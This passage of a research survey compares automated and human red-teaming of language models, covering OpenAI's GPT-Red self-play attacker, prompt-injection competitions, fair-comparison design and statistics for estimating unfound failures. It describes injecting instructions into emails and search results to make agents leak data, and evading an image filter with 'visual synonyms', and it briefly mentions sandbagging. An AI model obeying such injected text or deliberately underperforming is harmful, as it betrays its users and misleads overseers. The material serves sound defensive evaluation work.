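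Feng and colleagues used 100 attempts per request to predict the success rate at 1,000 attempts, with an average error of 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for a simpler baseline. They also found that the ranking of attack methods can change with the number of attempts. Against GPT-4.1-mini, randomly altering the text of a request had a lower success rate than a specially trained attacker at first but had overtaken it by the 15th attempt.

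The judge's errors also add up over many attempts. If a judge wrongly reports success for 1% of harmless replies, it has a 63% chance of raising at least one false alarm in 100 such replies. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) describes a case in which best-of-N sampling looked like the strongest attack but turned out to be the weakest after the researchers corrected for these errors.

When an attacker learns from earlier attempts what the target responds to, $p$ rises and the formula can err in the opposite direction. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) compared independent and sequential attempts by the same attacker, an internal OpenAI model without the usual training to refuse requests. The attacker had to get another model to break a developer's instruction. With the same number of queries, sequential attempts succeeded in a larger share of scenarios than independent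 ones, and the gap widened as the number of queries grew.

Learning from feedback doesn't always help, however. In *Red-TTT*, Hu, Li and colleagues (2026) gave a much smaller attacker, with 7 billion parameters, 120 attempts at each harmful request. Averaged over four target models and three ways of writing attacks, independent attempts broke 56% of the scenarios. PAIR and TAP, which show the attacker its earlier results, broke about 14% and 15%. A small model probably can't work out from a long record of failures what to do differently, and its revisions stay close to a bad first idea, whereas independent attempts start from different ideas.

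Hu and colleagues raised the share of scenarios the same small attacker broke to 72% by changing its weights during the attack. Their method divides the 120 attempts into rounds and applies one reinforcement-learning update after each round. Since a single success is enough, the update concentrates on the highest-scoring attacks instead of rewarding every above-average one. The updates start afresh for each scenario, so the attacker doesn't carry over what it learned from earlier ones.

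*Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) tested four families of automated attack on three of the best-defended models, Anthropic's Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, using 7,826 harmful requests. Fixed disguises for a request had almost stopped working, and most of the attacks that still worked were sequential, meaning they adapted to the model's replies.

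Many systems combine the two approaches. Nasr and colleagues ran their reinforcement-learning attacker in 32 separate sessions per attack, each with five attempts that built on one another.

### GPT-Red

OpenAI announced GPT-Red, an attacker trained by self-play, on July 15, 2026. In self-play, an attacking model and a defending model improve by training against each other. Wallace and colleagues describe one round of training as follows.

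1. The training program draws an environment, which consists of a conversation, a set of files and one defender from a collection of models.
2. It chooses a place where the attacker may write, such as the body of an email, and a goal, such as getting the defender to send private data to an outside address.
3. GPT-Red drafts attacks, tries them on the defender and submits a final version. The program discards the trial runs.
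4. Automatic checks test whether the final attack respects the rules. An invalid attack earns a reward of 0.
5. The program inserts the attack in the chosen place and lets the defender carry on from there.
6. It scores both sides, checking whether the attack reached its goal and whether the defender completed the user's task.
7. Reinforcement learning updates both the attacker and the defender.

Most of the environments are ordinary training tasks that OpenAI already had, with an added opening for an attacker. They cover web browsing, email and calendars, calls to other software, and programming. In some, GPT-Red has to put its attack into an image, such as an advertisement on a web page that the defender sees as a screenshot. Reusing tasks gives the attacker a wide range of realistic settings without anyone having to write each one.

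**What the attacker can see and change.** GPT-Red can alter only a single result from one of the defender's tools, or a small set of unprotected files. For example, it can replace one web search result, but it can't change how the search tool works or edit the user's instructions to the agent. It usually sees the user's latest message and the original text it will alter.

GPT-Red can also query the defender a limited number of times. After a trial run, it sometimes sees everything the defender did, and often the probability of each token in the defender's output, which can show that a failed attack came close to working. A real outsider seldom gets that much information. GPT-Red can also use a command line to write a script that sends the defender many variants of an attack at once. In one run, it found a secret PIN by repeatedly dividing the possible numbers into groups and testing which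 group contained the PIN.

Without checks on the attacks, reinforcement learning would favor any trick that earned a reward, including changes to parts of the conversation that no real attacker could reach. The checks combine ordinary code with language models, and may also limit an attack's length or format. In the jailbreak environments, they reject attacks that already contain the forbidden material and only ask for a translation, since the reply would give the user nothing new.

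**Opposed rewards.** GPT-Red is rewarded when a valid attack achieves its goal. In the indirect-injection environments, the defender must both ignore the attack and finish the user's task. A defender that refused to open any email would be safe from email attacks but would fail tasks that require reading email. In the jailbreak environments, a judge scores how close the defender's reply comes to the most harmful answer possible. GPT-Red is rewarded for raising that score and the defender for lowering it.

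Updating both sides keeps the task from becoming too easy for either. Wallace and colleagues studied this in controlled experiments with a different attacker (the internal model without refusal training) and a smaller GPT-5 model as the defender. The attacker's success rate rose when it found a new kind of attack, fell when the defender learned to resist it, and rose again with the next one. Simple attempts to override instructions appeared early, and attacks that imitate the defender's own reasoning came later. The researchers also tested saved versions of the two models against each other, and later attackers did better against nearly every version of the defender. An attacker trained against an unchanging defender did well against that one but worse against others.

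### Why GPT-Red trained against many defenders

In early experiments with a single defender, attackers often settled on a narrow class of attacks that worked against it. Tava found in *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026) that updating the defender delays this narrowing but does not prevent it. OpenAI's solution was to include many defenders, especially ones good at resisting different types of attack. An attacker that faces a different model each round gains less from memorizing one trick and more from using its queries to find that model's weaknesses.

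Wallace and colleagues checked this by training an early attacker against nine defenders with fixed weights. They replayed the attacks found against each defender on the other eight. The attacks didn't always transfer, so the attacker had apparently fitted them to particular targets. This is useful for finding each model's own weaknesses, but testing a model with attacks collected on another may underestimate how vulnerable it is.

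### The scale of the training

GPT-Red started from the weights of GPT-5.5, then OpenAI's best model, and its defenders included the company's most robust earlier models, up to GPT-5.5 itself. Training took about as much computing power as the reinforcement-learning stage of a recent GPT-5 production model. Wallace and colleagues call it the largest published safety training run of its kind, but they give its size only by that comparison. They also mixed in ordinary training tasks so that the attacker would stay good at following instructions and using software.

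Training made GPT-Red a better attacker than GPT-5.5 with the same tools. On ten tasks of stealing data from a coding agent, the two models made similar progress on the easy ones, but then GPT-5.5 stalled while GPT-Red kept finding successful attacks. GPT-Red also attacked an AI agent that runs a vending machine in OpenAI's office. It practiced on a simulation, then used what worked on the live agent. There it cut an item's price to 50 cents, got the agent to order an expensive product and offer it at the same price, and canceled another customer's order.

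OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-Red* (2026), reports that the attacker broke 84% of scenarios in a copy of the late-2025 competition, compared with 13% for the human participants. OpenAI has used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6, but keeps the attacker internal so that nobody else can use what it has learned. Its results may be weaker on images, multi-turn conversations and jailbreaks, because it has been trained less on these than on prompt injections in text.

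### Newer attackers

GPT-Red is probably no longer OpenAI's strongest attacker. In September 2026, OpenAI reported that it had tested GPT-6 Astra with its "latest internal red-teaming attackers".

Other researchers have looked for less compute-intensive ways to keep what an attacker learns. *Agent Against Agent*, from August 2026, presents PIMiner, an attacker that builds up knowledge from earlier attacks and uses it in later searches without training its weights. *RedEvoAgent*, from the same month, describes an attacker that keeps a written guide to which tools and strategies to try first and revises it after each batch of attacks. With the revised guide, the attacker succeeded more often and used fewer tools. The guide is plain text, so a different model can use it and a person can read what the attacker has learned.

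*PIPETTE* (November 2026) also uses reinforcement learning but changes the reward. Its attacker gets a higher reward for strategies not on a running list of those it has already used, and rewording a listed strategy doesn't make it new.

### What people still supply

All of these attackers search within a problem that people have set for them. When OpenAI's researchers built the environments for GPT-Red, they decided that an email assistant was worth attacking, that leaking data counted as harm, and that a real attacker could edit a search result but not the search tool. A mistake in any of these decisions affects every attack that follows. If the researchers let GPT-Red edit something a real attacker couldn't, it will find failures that could never happen in practice. It will also never test a type of file that outsiders can edit but the researchers left out.

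People also help with the search. Nasr and colleagues gave their reinforcement-learning attacker the part of each defense's paper that explained how the defense worked, and wrote a different scoring rule for each defense. They then checked the successful attacks by hand to make sure none had merely exploited the scoring rule.

Models have taken over some of this preparation. In November 2024, OpenAI described using a model to brainstorm goals for an attacker and to judge whether the attacker had reached them. Padmakumar and colleagues chose a list of goals from garak, an open-source program for testing language models, and had a large model write specific examples of each goal, ways to disguise the request, and the criteria for success, which the judge used to decide the rewards. This produced 36,220 training prompts.

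That saves a lot of work, but an error in the model's criteria can affect thousands of rewards before anyone notices. To guard against this, Padmakumar and colleagues judged the attacks on held-out goals with garak's own detectors, which weren't used in training. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that people may think of scenarios or whole classes of attack that GPT-Red never produces, a gap that better judging wouldn't close.

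## What direct comparisons have found

Three studies compare human and automated attackers on the same scenarios, and their results conflict on which does better. In one, a crowd broke every scenario and an automated search broke 69%. In another, people who automated their attacks solved 69.5% of challenges, compared with 47.6% for people who worked by hand. In the third, OpenAI's GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of scenarios and human attackers in 13%. But the human figures measure different things: a crowd's combined result, a typical user's result, and the average result of a single attack.

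Earlier evidence mostly favored people. In a 2024 study by Li and colleagues, people who tried to jailbreak models over several turns of conversation often got past defenses that had withstood automated attacks. Those automated attacks mostly used a single message, so the people also had more opportunity to adapt. In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues still described automated methods as slow, expensive and "routinely outperformed by expert humans".

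### A crowd against one search

Nasr and colleagues ran an online competition with more than 500 participants and compared its results with those of their own evolutionary search. Both attacked agents from AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated workplaces and travel bookings, by planting text in material the agents would read. They overlapped in 29 scenarios, each a combination of a task, a model and a defense.

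The crowd broke all 29 scenarios, where a scenario counts as broken if any participant succeeded. The automated search broke 20 (69%) within its limit of 800 queries per scenario. Only three people attempted every scenario. The best of them reached 75%, and the other two did worse than the search.

The crowd broke every scenario, with as many as 500 people attempting each one, while the automated search ran only once, and its results vary a lot from run to run. If every run had an independent 69% chance of breaking each scenario, two runs would break about 90% of scenarios and three would break about 97%. The real gain would be smaller, since some of the nine scenarios the search didn't break are presumably hard for it on every run.

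The best individual beat the search by about two scenarios, which could easily be chance. A 95% confidence interval around the search's 69% runs from roughly 51% to 83%, which is too narrow because the 29 scenarios are not independent. For each defense, the organizers chose one user task and one attacker task and repeated the pair with several models. People also put more effort into some scenarios than others, and Nasr and colleagues say the result would be more reliable if everyone had made the same number of attempts at each.

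Several of the conditions favored the search. Participants saw false model names and didn't know whether a defense was running. When the search attacked a defense that scans text for injections, it received the scanner's confidence score. To score points, participants had to get the agent to finish both the user's task and the attacker's, whereas the search had to achieve only the attacker's. (In the published totals, an attack by either side counts if the agent finished the attacker's task.) Shorter attacks earned more points, and the shortest in each challenge won $200, so participants spent some of their effort trimming attacks that already worked.

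The success rates per submission were far below 100%. In the challenge that used Prompt Sandwiching, a defense that repeats the user's request after the untrusted material, only 0.2% of submissions succeeded against GPT-5 Mini. Some rates were higher with a defense in place. Against Gemini 2.5 Flash, 28.8% of submissions succeeded without the Spotlighting defense and 43.7% with it. This is probably because different people attempted the two versions, or because the same people reused in one what had worked in the other, rather than because Spotlighting helped the attackers that much.

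### People with scripts and people without

The comparison with the most data comes from Crucible, a public platform where users try to extract secrets from protected models or defeat them in other ways. Mulla, Dawson and colleagues (2025), in *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming*, analyzed 214,271 attempts by 1,674 users on 30 challenges. All of them worked at Dreadnode, which built the platform.

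Crucible users chose between a chat window for manual work and a programming interface for scripts. The researchers had to infer from the logs which sessions were automated. They labeled sessions with more than 1,000 requests, or more than 40 within a minute, as automated, and sessions with 10 or fewer requests as manual. A statistical classifier and two language models sorted the rest by volume, timing and content. The two language models often disagreed, with one flagging 580 sessions as automated and the other 881.

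Each pairing of a user with a challenge counted as a success if the user ever solved the challenge, however many attempts it took. Of roughly 6,600 pairs, 347 involved some automation, and 69.5% of those were successes, compared with 47.6% of the purely manual pairs.

More than half of the 347 "automated" pairs mixed scripts with manual work. These mixed pairs succeeded 63.1% of the time, compared with 76.9% for the purely automated ones. Someone who quickly solves a challenge by hand or with a script has no reason to try the other approach, so the mixed group contains many people whose first approach had failed. Its lower success rate therefore doesn't mean that manual work reduced anyone's chances.

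Differences in effort are a bigger problem for the comparison. Automated sessions averaged 472.5 attempts, compared with 8.0 for manual ones. The sorting rules partly guaranteed this gap, since anyone who gave up after three attempts went into the manual group and anyone who made 1,001 went into the automated one. Automation may have done better mainly because scripts don't get tired. In one session that Mulla and colleagues describe, a script got a model to reveal a protected database table on its 614th attempt. In another, a person working by hand got a secret out of a model in 12 attempts by presenting the request as a guessing game.

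Users who can write such scripts probably also know more about security, which would raise their success rate with either method. But people tend to automate challenges they have failed to solve by hand, which should lower the success rate of automation. Comparing users within each challenge removes some of this distortion, and automation had the higher success rate in 25 of the 30 challenges. On many of those, however, only a handful of users had automated.

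Successful manual attacks took a median of 1.5 minutes, compared with 11.6 minutes for automated attacks. Mulla and colleagues caution that this does not mean manual attacks are faster in general, because the quick manual solutions came mostly from challenges that nobody needed to automate.

Crucible's automated attackers were mostly people running programs they had written or adapted, so the study compares people who used a tool with people who didn't. It is reasonable evidence that a person who runs a script solves more challenges than one who doesn't. It is much weaker evidence of how an attacker such as GPT-Red would compare with a skilled person.

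### What GPT-Red's 84% and 13% count

OpenAI compared GPT-Red with humans using an internal copy of the late-2025 competition, with GPT-5.1 as the target. It reported in its announcement that GPT-Red succeeded on 84% of scenarios, compared to 13% for humans.

Wallace and colleagues describe the human result of 13% as an average attack success rate. It was about the same as the rate for GPT-5.5 when that model wrote a single attack without testing it on the target. The 13% therefore appears to be how often a human attack worked on average, which is much lower than the share of scenarios the whole crowd broke together.

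Data from the original competition support this reading. Dziemian and colleagues built a benchmark from the successful attacks, keeping at most nine per model and scenario. It includes 109 attacks that succeeded against GPT-5.1. Twelve scenarios could supply only 108, so the crowd must have broken GPT-5.1 in at least 13 of the 37 scenarios in the final results, or 35%. The true share is probably higher, since many scenarios supplied fewer than nine attacks.

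The crowd also had less time with GPT-5.1 than with the other models, because GPT-5.1 was added only for the second main wave. Successes against several other models began to come faster somewhere between 4,000 and 9,000 attempts, perhaps because participants had started reusing a method that worked. GPT-5.1 was the only model that didn't get that many attempts.

Across all 13 models in the competition, 12.8% of submissions succeeded, close to OpenAI's 13%. But the 12.8% includes attacks on models that were much easier to break than GPT-5.1, and neither team connects the two figures.

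Wallace and colleagues' account of the comparison doesn't give the number of human attacks behind the 13%, or how many times GPT-Red could query GPT-5.1 before submitting. If each human attack had an independent 13% chance of success, 13 attacks per scenario would break about 84% of scenarios. This overestimates the human attackers' success, because the attacks aren't independent and most of them fail in a hard scenario. Still, a modest difference in the number of attempts could account for much of the gap between 13% and 84%.

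The human participants and GPT-Red could both test drafts before submitting an attack. If OpenAI's average includes every human attempt, it counts the participants' failed drafts but not GPT-Red's. If it includes only submissions, the two figures are more comparable.

When GPT-5.5 could try its attacks on the target, its success rate rose well above the human average without further training. GPT-Red, which OpenAI had trained for red-teaming, did better still. On this test, then, GPT-Red's advantage over the human attackers comes partly from practicing on the target and partly from its training.

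GPT-Red had also trained against other GPT-5 series models, though apparently not GPT-5.1 itself, and had not seen these scenarios. The human participants knew each model only by a false name. GPT-5.1 may also have been an easy target for a persistent attacker. The Decoder reported that attack rates against models such as GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro had reached 92% on a Gray Swan benchmark.

In a footnote, Wallace and colleagues caution that the result does not make GPT-Red "universally better than human red-teamers", because people may still think of attacks it would miss. The test could not measure people's ability to find new scenarios, because it gave both sides the scenario and the goal.

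### The crowd, the best person and the average attack

The table sets out what each study counted.

| Study | Human result | What it describes | Automated result | What it describes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nasr and colleagues | 100% | Any success by a crowd of up to 500 | 69% | One search with up to 800 queries |
| Nasr and colleagues | 75% | The best of three individuals | 69% | The same search |
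| Mulla and colleagues | 47.6% | One user working by hand | 69.5% | One user with at least some automation |
| Wallace and colleagues | 13% | An average human attack | 84% | An attack revised after trial runs |

People do best when the human figure is the success rate of a whole crowd and worst when it is that of an average attack. For example, if 500 people attack one scenario and each independently has a 1% chance of breaking it, the chance that all of them fail is $0.99^{500}$, or about 0.7%. The same attacks therefore give a success rate of 1% for the average attacker and about 99.3% for the crowd.

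Real attackers aren't independent, because they read the same posts and papers and copy what worked last time. Suppose the 500 people split into equal groups, and everyone in a group tries the same idea, which works for all of them or for none. Each person still has a 1% chance of success, but the crowd now makes only one independent attempt per group.

| People sharing each idea | Separate ideas | Chance that the crowd succeeds |
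|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 99.3% |
| 2 | 250 | 91.9% |
| 10 | 50 | 39.5% |
| 50 | 10 | 9.6% |
| 500 | 1 | 1.0% |

This happens whenever attackers tend to succeed and fail in the same scenarios, even if they don't copy one another exactly. If the chance of success varies between scenarios according to a Beta distribution with a mean of 1%, a correlation of 0.01 between any two attackers' results lowers the crowd's figure from 99.3% to about 83%. A correlation of 0.1 lowers it to about 31%.

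Unequal skill has a different effect. If 490 of the 500 people have no chance and the other ten have a 50% chance each, the average is still 1%. The crowd still succeeds 99.9% of the time if the ten work independently, but it would do just as well without the other 490. Losing a few of the ten would barely lower the success rate, but having all ten rely on one person's idea would lower it a lot. The competitions described earlier, in which a few dozen people produced most of the successes, were probably more like this example than like 500 equally skilled attackers.

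Sharing ideas can also help a crowd, because an attacker who copies a working method has a much higher chance of success than 1%. Sharing raises the average attacker's success rate but reduces the number of separate ideas. In the late-2025 competition, nine people submitted versions of the same reusable attack. Dziemian and colleagues suggest that participants with similar attacks may simply have known the same published techniques.

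The calculation also applies to automated attackers. The 800 queries of an evolutionary search are far from independent, because each new attack is a variation on earlier ones. Restarting the search from scratch makes a different kind of attack more likely, although the same model writes the attacks each time and may repeat the same patterns.

### Budgets, feedback and dates

The result of any comparison also depends on how much time and how many attempts each side gets. A person may think for ten minutes about one attempt, while a program makes hundreds in that time. Equal numbers of attempts therefore favor people, who put more thought into each one, while equal time lets the program make many more attempts. Nasr and colleagues found that the crowd needed fewer queries overall than the automated search, and that the best participant needed as few as 50. They warn, however, that a program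 can use far more queries and still be the better attacker if it finishes sooner or finds more successful attacks.

The evolutionary search and GPT-Red could also learn from detailed feedback on failed attacks, including ratings from AI models, whereas a person who sees only a refusal has to guess how close the attack came. Some of the automated methods' advantage might disappear if people got the same ratings, though nobody knows how much they would use them.

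The studies were also done at different times in a fast-moving field. Crucible's data run from February 2024 to March 2025, when most of its automation consisted of scripts. In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues concluded that humans were superior, "at least for now". GPT-Red, which used a very large training run, appeared nine months later. Its result could reflect better automated attackers, but it is impossible to say how much because the definition of human success also changed.

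GPT-Red's success rate in the same copy of the competition fell below 4% when the target was the newer GPT-5.6. OpenAI also replayed the human attacks from 2025 on GPT-5.6, and none of them worked, though the judge mistakenly recorded one success. Nobody had revised those attacks for the new model, so their failure doesn't show that people can't break it. GPT-Red could adapt, but OpenAI had trained GPT-5.6 to resist GPT-Red in particular. A new crowd might therefore find weaknesses that GPT-Red misses, but neither result shows whether it would.

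### A fair comparison

Chouldechova and colleagues argue that two success rates can be compared only if they estimate quantities that are themselves comparable. They liken many published comparisons to a medical trial that compares three-year survival under one treatment with two-year survival under another. Comparing a crowd's combined result with a single run of a program is a similar mistake, unless the question is whether that particular crowd finds more than that particular run.

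Network security offers a partial model for a better test, in which humans and AI agents attack the same real target in a single experiment. *Conducting The First Live Enterprise Comparison Between Agents and Human Professionals* (Jones, 2025) describes an experiment by Stanford University and Gray Swan in which AI agents and professional penetration testers, whom companies hire to break into their systems, worked on the same live enterprise network. Agents built for the purpose outperformed most of the professionals. The result doesn't carry over to attacks on AI models, because the targets were computer systems.

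A fair comparison of attacks on AI models could work as follows.

1. The organizers write several hundred new scenarios and choose a target that neither side has practiced on. Twenty-nine scenarios are too few. Reliably telling a true success rate of 69% from one of 75% would take several hundred, even with both sides attacking the same ones.
2. Both sides get the same information about the task, the target and any defense. They see the same replies, and either both receive scores for failed attempts or neither does.
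3. The organizers recruit people with a known range of skills and assign them to scenarios at random. Everyone gets the same number of attempts and the same time in each scenario, and nobody can skip the hard ones.
4. A randomly chosen half of the people may use automation and the other half may not. This would remove the main weakness of the Crucible data, where users chose for themselves.
5. The automated attacker runs many times from a fresh start, with the same limits on attempts as a person. A second set of runs has the same limit on time instead.
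6. Each person and each run submits one final attack per scenario. The organizers run it several times, because an attack that works once may fail the next time. When Dziemian and colleagues reran successful attacks on the Claude and GPT models they had originally broken, at least half worked again, but by no means all.
7. The organizers keep a record of every attempt, including abandoned drafts, with the time and money spent on it.

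The results should show how the share of scenarios broken grows with team size. The organizers could draw many random groups of 1, 5, 20 and 100 people, count the scenarios that at least one member of each group broke, and do the same with groups of automated runs. If a single run broke as many scenarios as a typical group of 20 people, for instance, a developer would learn far more from that than from comparing one run with the entire crowd. Random groups would also reflect how much people's ideas overlap, since each extra member adds little when everyone tries the same thing.

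The same judge should assess both sides without knowing who wrote each attack, but that alone doesn't make the verdicts equally accurate. If $\alpha$ is the true success rate, $t$ the share of real successes that the judge recognizes and $f$ the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes, the measured rate will on average be

$$t\alpha + f(1-\alpha)$$

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which attacks on two models each succeed half the time. The judge correctly labels 80% of each model's replies, yet the measured success rates are 60% and 46%, because it raises more false alarms on the first model and misses more successes on the second. The same could happen when comparing two kinds of attacker. Some automated attacks add meaningless strings of characters, which can produce muddled replies that a judge mistakes for success. The organizers should have people check a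 sample of verdicts from each side and report the judge's errors separately.

The test also needs a baseline that requires no skill, such as sending the plain harmful request repeatedly. Chouldechova and colleagues tried this on a small version of Meta's Llama 2, which an earlier study had ranked among the safest models it tested. With the randomness of the model's replies turned up, 83% of the requests got at least one reply that was judged successful in 50 tries. The best of the 17 jailbreaking methods in the earlier study reached 88%, although with a somewhat different judge. If a human or automated attacker barely beats this baseline, its success comes mostly from the number of attempts.

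## Coverage of possible failures

A red-teaming exercise can miss a failure because the attackers didn't search well enough or because nobody asked them to look for it. In the late-2025 competition, attackers broke Claude Opus 4.5 in 13 of the 37 scenarios, and more attacks might have broken it in others. But only one specified harmful action counted as a success in each scenario, so more attacks would not have revealed a kind of harm that all 37 left out.

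Most published comparisons between people and programs measure only how well each side finds the types of failure on a fixed list. Wei and colleagues, for instance, define coverage as the share of threat categories in which at least one attack scores above a set threshold. They list six categories, including data theft, misuse of software tools and sandbagging (a model deliberately underperforming). Their program found 47 vulnerabilities in OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, while experts working by hand found 12 with the same number of queries. The program found vulnerabilities in all six categories, which is full coverage by this definition. A racist joke or dangerous medical advice wouldn't have counted, because neither fits a listed category.

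### Estimating what remains unfound

Ecologists use statistics to estimate how many insect species their traps have missed. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) applied these statistics to fuzzing, a kind of software testing in which one program feeds another huge numbers of generated inputs. The same methods can work for red-teaming if the organizer sorts successful attacks into types, such as those that make the model leak a home address or insult a religion.

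Suppose that attackers have made $n$ successful attacks of $S$ different types. Let $f_1$ be the number of types seen exactly once and $f_2$ the number seen exactly twice. The Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next success will be of a new type is

$$\hat{U} = \frac{f_1}{n}$$

Alan Turing devised this estimate while breaking Enigma codes in the Second World War, and his colleague I. J. Good published it in 1953. It works because a success that is the only one of its type among the $n$ successes would have been a new discovery for someone who had seen only the rest. The chance that a randomly picked success is the only one of its type is $f_1/n$.

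The Chao1 estimate gives the total number of types, including those that nobody has found yet:

$$\hat{S} = S + \frac{f_1^2}{2f_2}$$

If many types have turned up once ($f_1$) and few have turned up twice ($f_2$), many types are probably still missing. Suppose that each rare type turns up $\lambda$ times on average in a search of this size. The chances of seeing it zero, one or two times are about $e^{-\lambda}$, $\lambda e^{-\lambda}$ and $\lambda^2 e^{-\lambda}/2$. The expected number of unseen types is then the square of the expected $f_1$ divided by twice the expected $f_2$. If some rare types are rarer than others, the true number is higher than this formula gives, so Chao1 is a lower bound.

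If 1,000 successful attacks include 60 types, with 12 types seen once and 6 seen twice, the chance that the next success is a new type is 12/1,000, or 1.2%. The estimated total is 60 + 144/12 = 72 types. By this estimate, 12 types, a sixth of the total, are still missing, though a developer who looked only at the 1.2% might conclude that the search was nearly finished. Each missing type would account for only about one success in 1,000, but a rare failure can do more harm than a common one.

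The same counts help an organizer decide whether to continue. At 1.2%, the next new type should take about 83 more successes. If 3.2% of attempts succeed, as in the late-2025 competition, that means roughly 2,600 attempts. For a longer extension, the expected number of new types in the next $m$ successes is

$$M\left(1-\left(1+\frac{f_1}{nM}\right)^{-m}\right)$$

where $M$ is the estimated number of missing types, here 12. Another 1,000 successes should therefore reveal seven or eight new types, compared with 60 from the first 1,000. Ecologists usually avoid extrapolating beyond twice the original sample, which would be 2,000 successes in this case.

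Good–Turing is also useful when no attack has succeeded. Böhme recommends sorting all the inputs by the behavior they cause, harmless or not. If nobody has seen an error, any error would be a new type of behavior, so $f_1/n$ is an estimated upper limit on the chance that the next input causes one. If 10,000 attempts on a chatbot produced only harmless replies, and 40 kinds of reply appeared exactly once, the limit would be 0.4% per attempt. It would apply only to further attempts by the same attacker using the same methods.

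### When the estimates go wrong

All of these figures depend on what counts as a type. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) applies Good–Turing to deployed machine-learning systems and treats choosing an equivalent for "species" as a key step. If every wording is its own type, all 1,000 successes are one of a kind and the estimated chance that the next is new is 100%. If the only type is "the model broke a rule", the estimate is zero. Real classifications fall between these extremes but can still differ greatly. When Dziemian and colleagues grouped their participants' attack strategies, they started with nearly 1,000 clusters and condensed them to 27. Organizers should therefore choose the types before the attacks begin and also report estimates for a coarser and a finer classification.

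Repeating attacks can make a search look complete when it isn't. Suppose that in the example, everyone who finds one of the 12 rarest types repeats the attack on a second model. No type has then been seen only once, so the Good–Turing estimate of the chance of a new type is 0% and the Chao1 estimate of the total is 60, although the attackers have learned nothing new about the types still unfound. Competitions that pay for each pairing of model and scenario encourage this kind of repetition.

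Counting people instead of attacks reduces the problem. A type that only one person found then counts as seen once, however often that person used it. For example, the attack that one participant adapted 63 times in late 2025 would count once. But people who learned the same trick from the same website would still count as independent discoverers, so the estimate of what remains undiscovered could still be too low.

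Both estimates also require the chance of finding each type to stay roughly constant. Attackers who learn from their results violate this condition, as do organizers who add new models partway through. Böhme shows the effect with a fuzzer that saves any input reaching new parts of a program and tries variations on it. Ten minutes into a test of image software, the fuzzer had run 70.5% of the program's statements. The forecast for five minutes later was 71.7%, but the actual figure was 83.3%. Later forecasts were mostly within a percentage point of the actual figure, because the fuzzer was making fewer discoveries that changed its search.

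The set of failures found in a red-teaming competition might never stabilize. One participant's new idea can reveal a whole group of failures. Retraining a model can also remove some types of failure and introduce others, so an estimate of coverage for one version doesn't apply to the next.

### A straight line of successes

Dziemian and colleagues plotted total successes against the number of attempts for each model, and the lines were nearly straight. The plot counts successes, not new kinds of failure, so it doesn't show that the models had an endless supply of different weaknesses. A participant who reuses one working method at a steady rate also produces a straight line. The organizers removed exact duplicates for the same model and scenario, but an attack with a few words changed still counted as another success. Repetition can also make the line steeper, as probably happened with Kimi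 K2 and DeepSeek V3.1 when participants discovered templates that worked across many scenarios.

In the worked example, attackers with a constant success rate would need as many attempts for the second 1,000 successes as for the first. Successes would therefore rise in a straight line, but the number of types of failure found would reach 60 after the first 1,000 successes and only about 68 after the second.

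The straight lines are good evidence that attackers were not running out of ways to score. To learn whether attackers were still finding new failures, the organizers would have to plot how many types, or at least scenarios, had been broken for the first time.

### Failures that nobody listed

Even a perfect estimate covers only what the search could have found. Böhme compares this to a light trap, which may not attract insects that are insensitive to light. Leaving the trap out for more nights wouldn't catch them. The main argument for using people is that their languages, cultures and professions, or simply their ordinary use of a product, lead them to failures that the organizers never thought to list.

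Ahmad and colleagues describe several failures that OpenAI's external testers found, including GPT-4o's imitation of users' voices. Testers of the DALL-E image generator evaded its filter for sexual images with "visual synonyms", which describe something that looks like the forbidden subject. OpenAI strengthened the filter before release. Testers of GPT-4 discovered that it could encrypt and decrypt text, so OpenAI began studying whether one model could encode a message for another to decode.

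OpenAI then used some of these discoveries to build automated tests. For DALL-E 3, it used GPT-4 to write more prompts based on the testers' examples. This lets automated tests check for a failure that one person noticed. These cases show that people can find failures that no one had listed, but not how often they do, or whether a program would have found the same ones.

*Adversarial Nibbler* (Quaye, Parrish and colleagues, 2024) describes a public competition to find more visual-synonym failures, in which an innocent-looking prompt produces a harmful image. OpenAI had acknowledged that its early testing of DALL-E 2 covered such cases poorly. In the first round, from July to October 2023, 214 people tried at least one prompt and 88 made at least one submission. The round produced over 10,000 prompt-image pairs from five models.

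The organizers defined four broad kinds of harm, but participants could also select "other" and describe a harm or an attack in their own words. Competitions with a fixed goal usually don't let participants extend the list in this way. Many of the 10,000 pairs could show the same weakness, though, so their number doesn't measure how many different weaknesses participants found.

### Singapore's multilingual exercises

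In late 2024, Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) and the nonprofit Humane Intelligence tested four models for cultural bias. According to IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge Evaluation Report* (2025), 54 experts in fields such as linguistics and sociology took part in person. They came from nine Asian countries. Another 308 people from seven countries joined online.

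Before the exercise, the experts from each country named the biases that most concerned them. The organizers' table had nine categories, such as gender, religion and disability. India's experts added caste, and South Korea's added physical appearance.

Participants had to write as ordinary users would and avoid hacking tricks. The scoring rewarded breadth, with bonus points for finding bias in most of the categories and for every ten unique successes by a team. In half a day, the experts flagged 2,209 replies, of which human judges confirmed 1,335 as biased. Participants got 86.1% of the confirmed replies with a single prompt, though the scoring also encouraged brevity by giving three points for a success with one prompt and one point for a success with three. Failures that emerge only in long conversations would have been easy to miss.

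The table gives the share of flagged replies that the judges confirmed.

| Kind of bias | English | Regional languages |
|---|---|---|
| Gender | 47.2% | 69.6% |
| Geography or national identity | 48.9% | 64.8% |
| Race, religion or ethnicity | 55.6% | 63.8% |
| Social and economic status | 46.2% | 66.2% |
| Other concerns ("unique challenges") | 44.3% | 77.3% |
| **All** | **49.2% of 829** | **67.2% of 1,380** |

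These figures leave out every reply that participants didn't flag, so they are not attack success rates. The gap between the languages may reflect weaker safeguards, but participants may also have been better at provoking bias in their own language. Different judges scored the English and regional-language replies, and people disagree about what counts as harmful bias. IMDA treats the results as indicative. The higher figure in every regional-language row is still a good reason to test in those languages.

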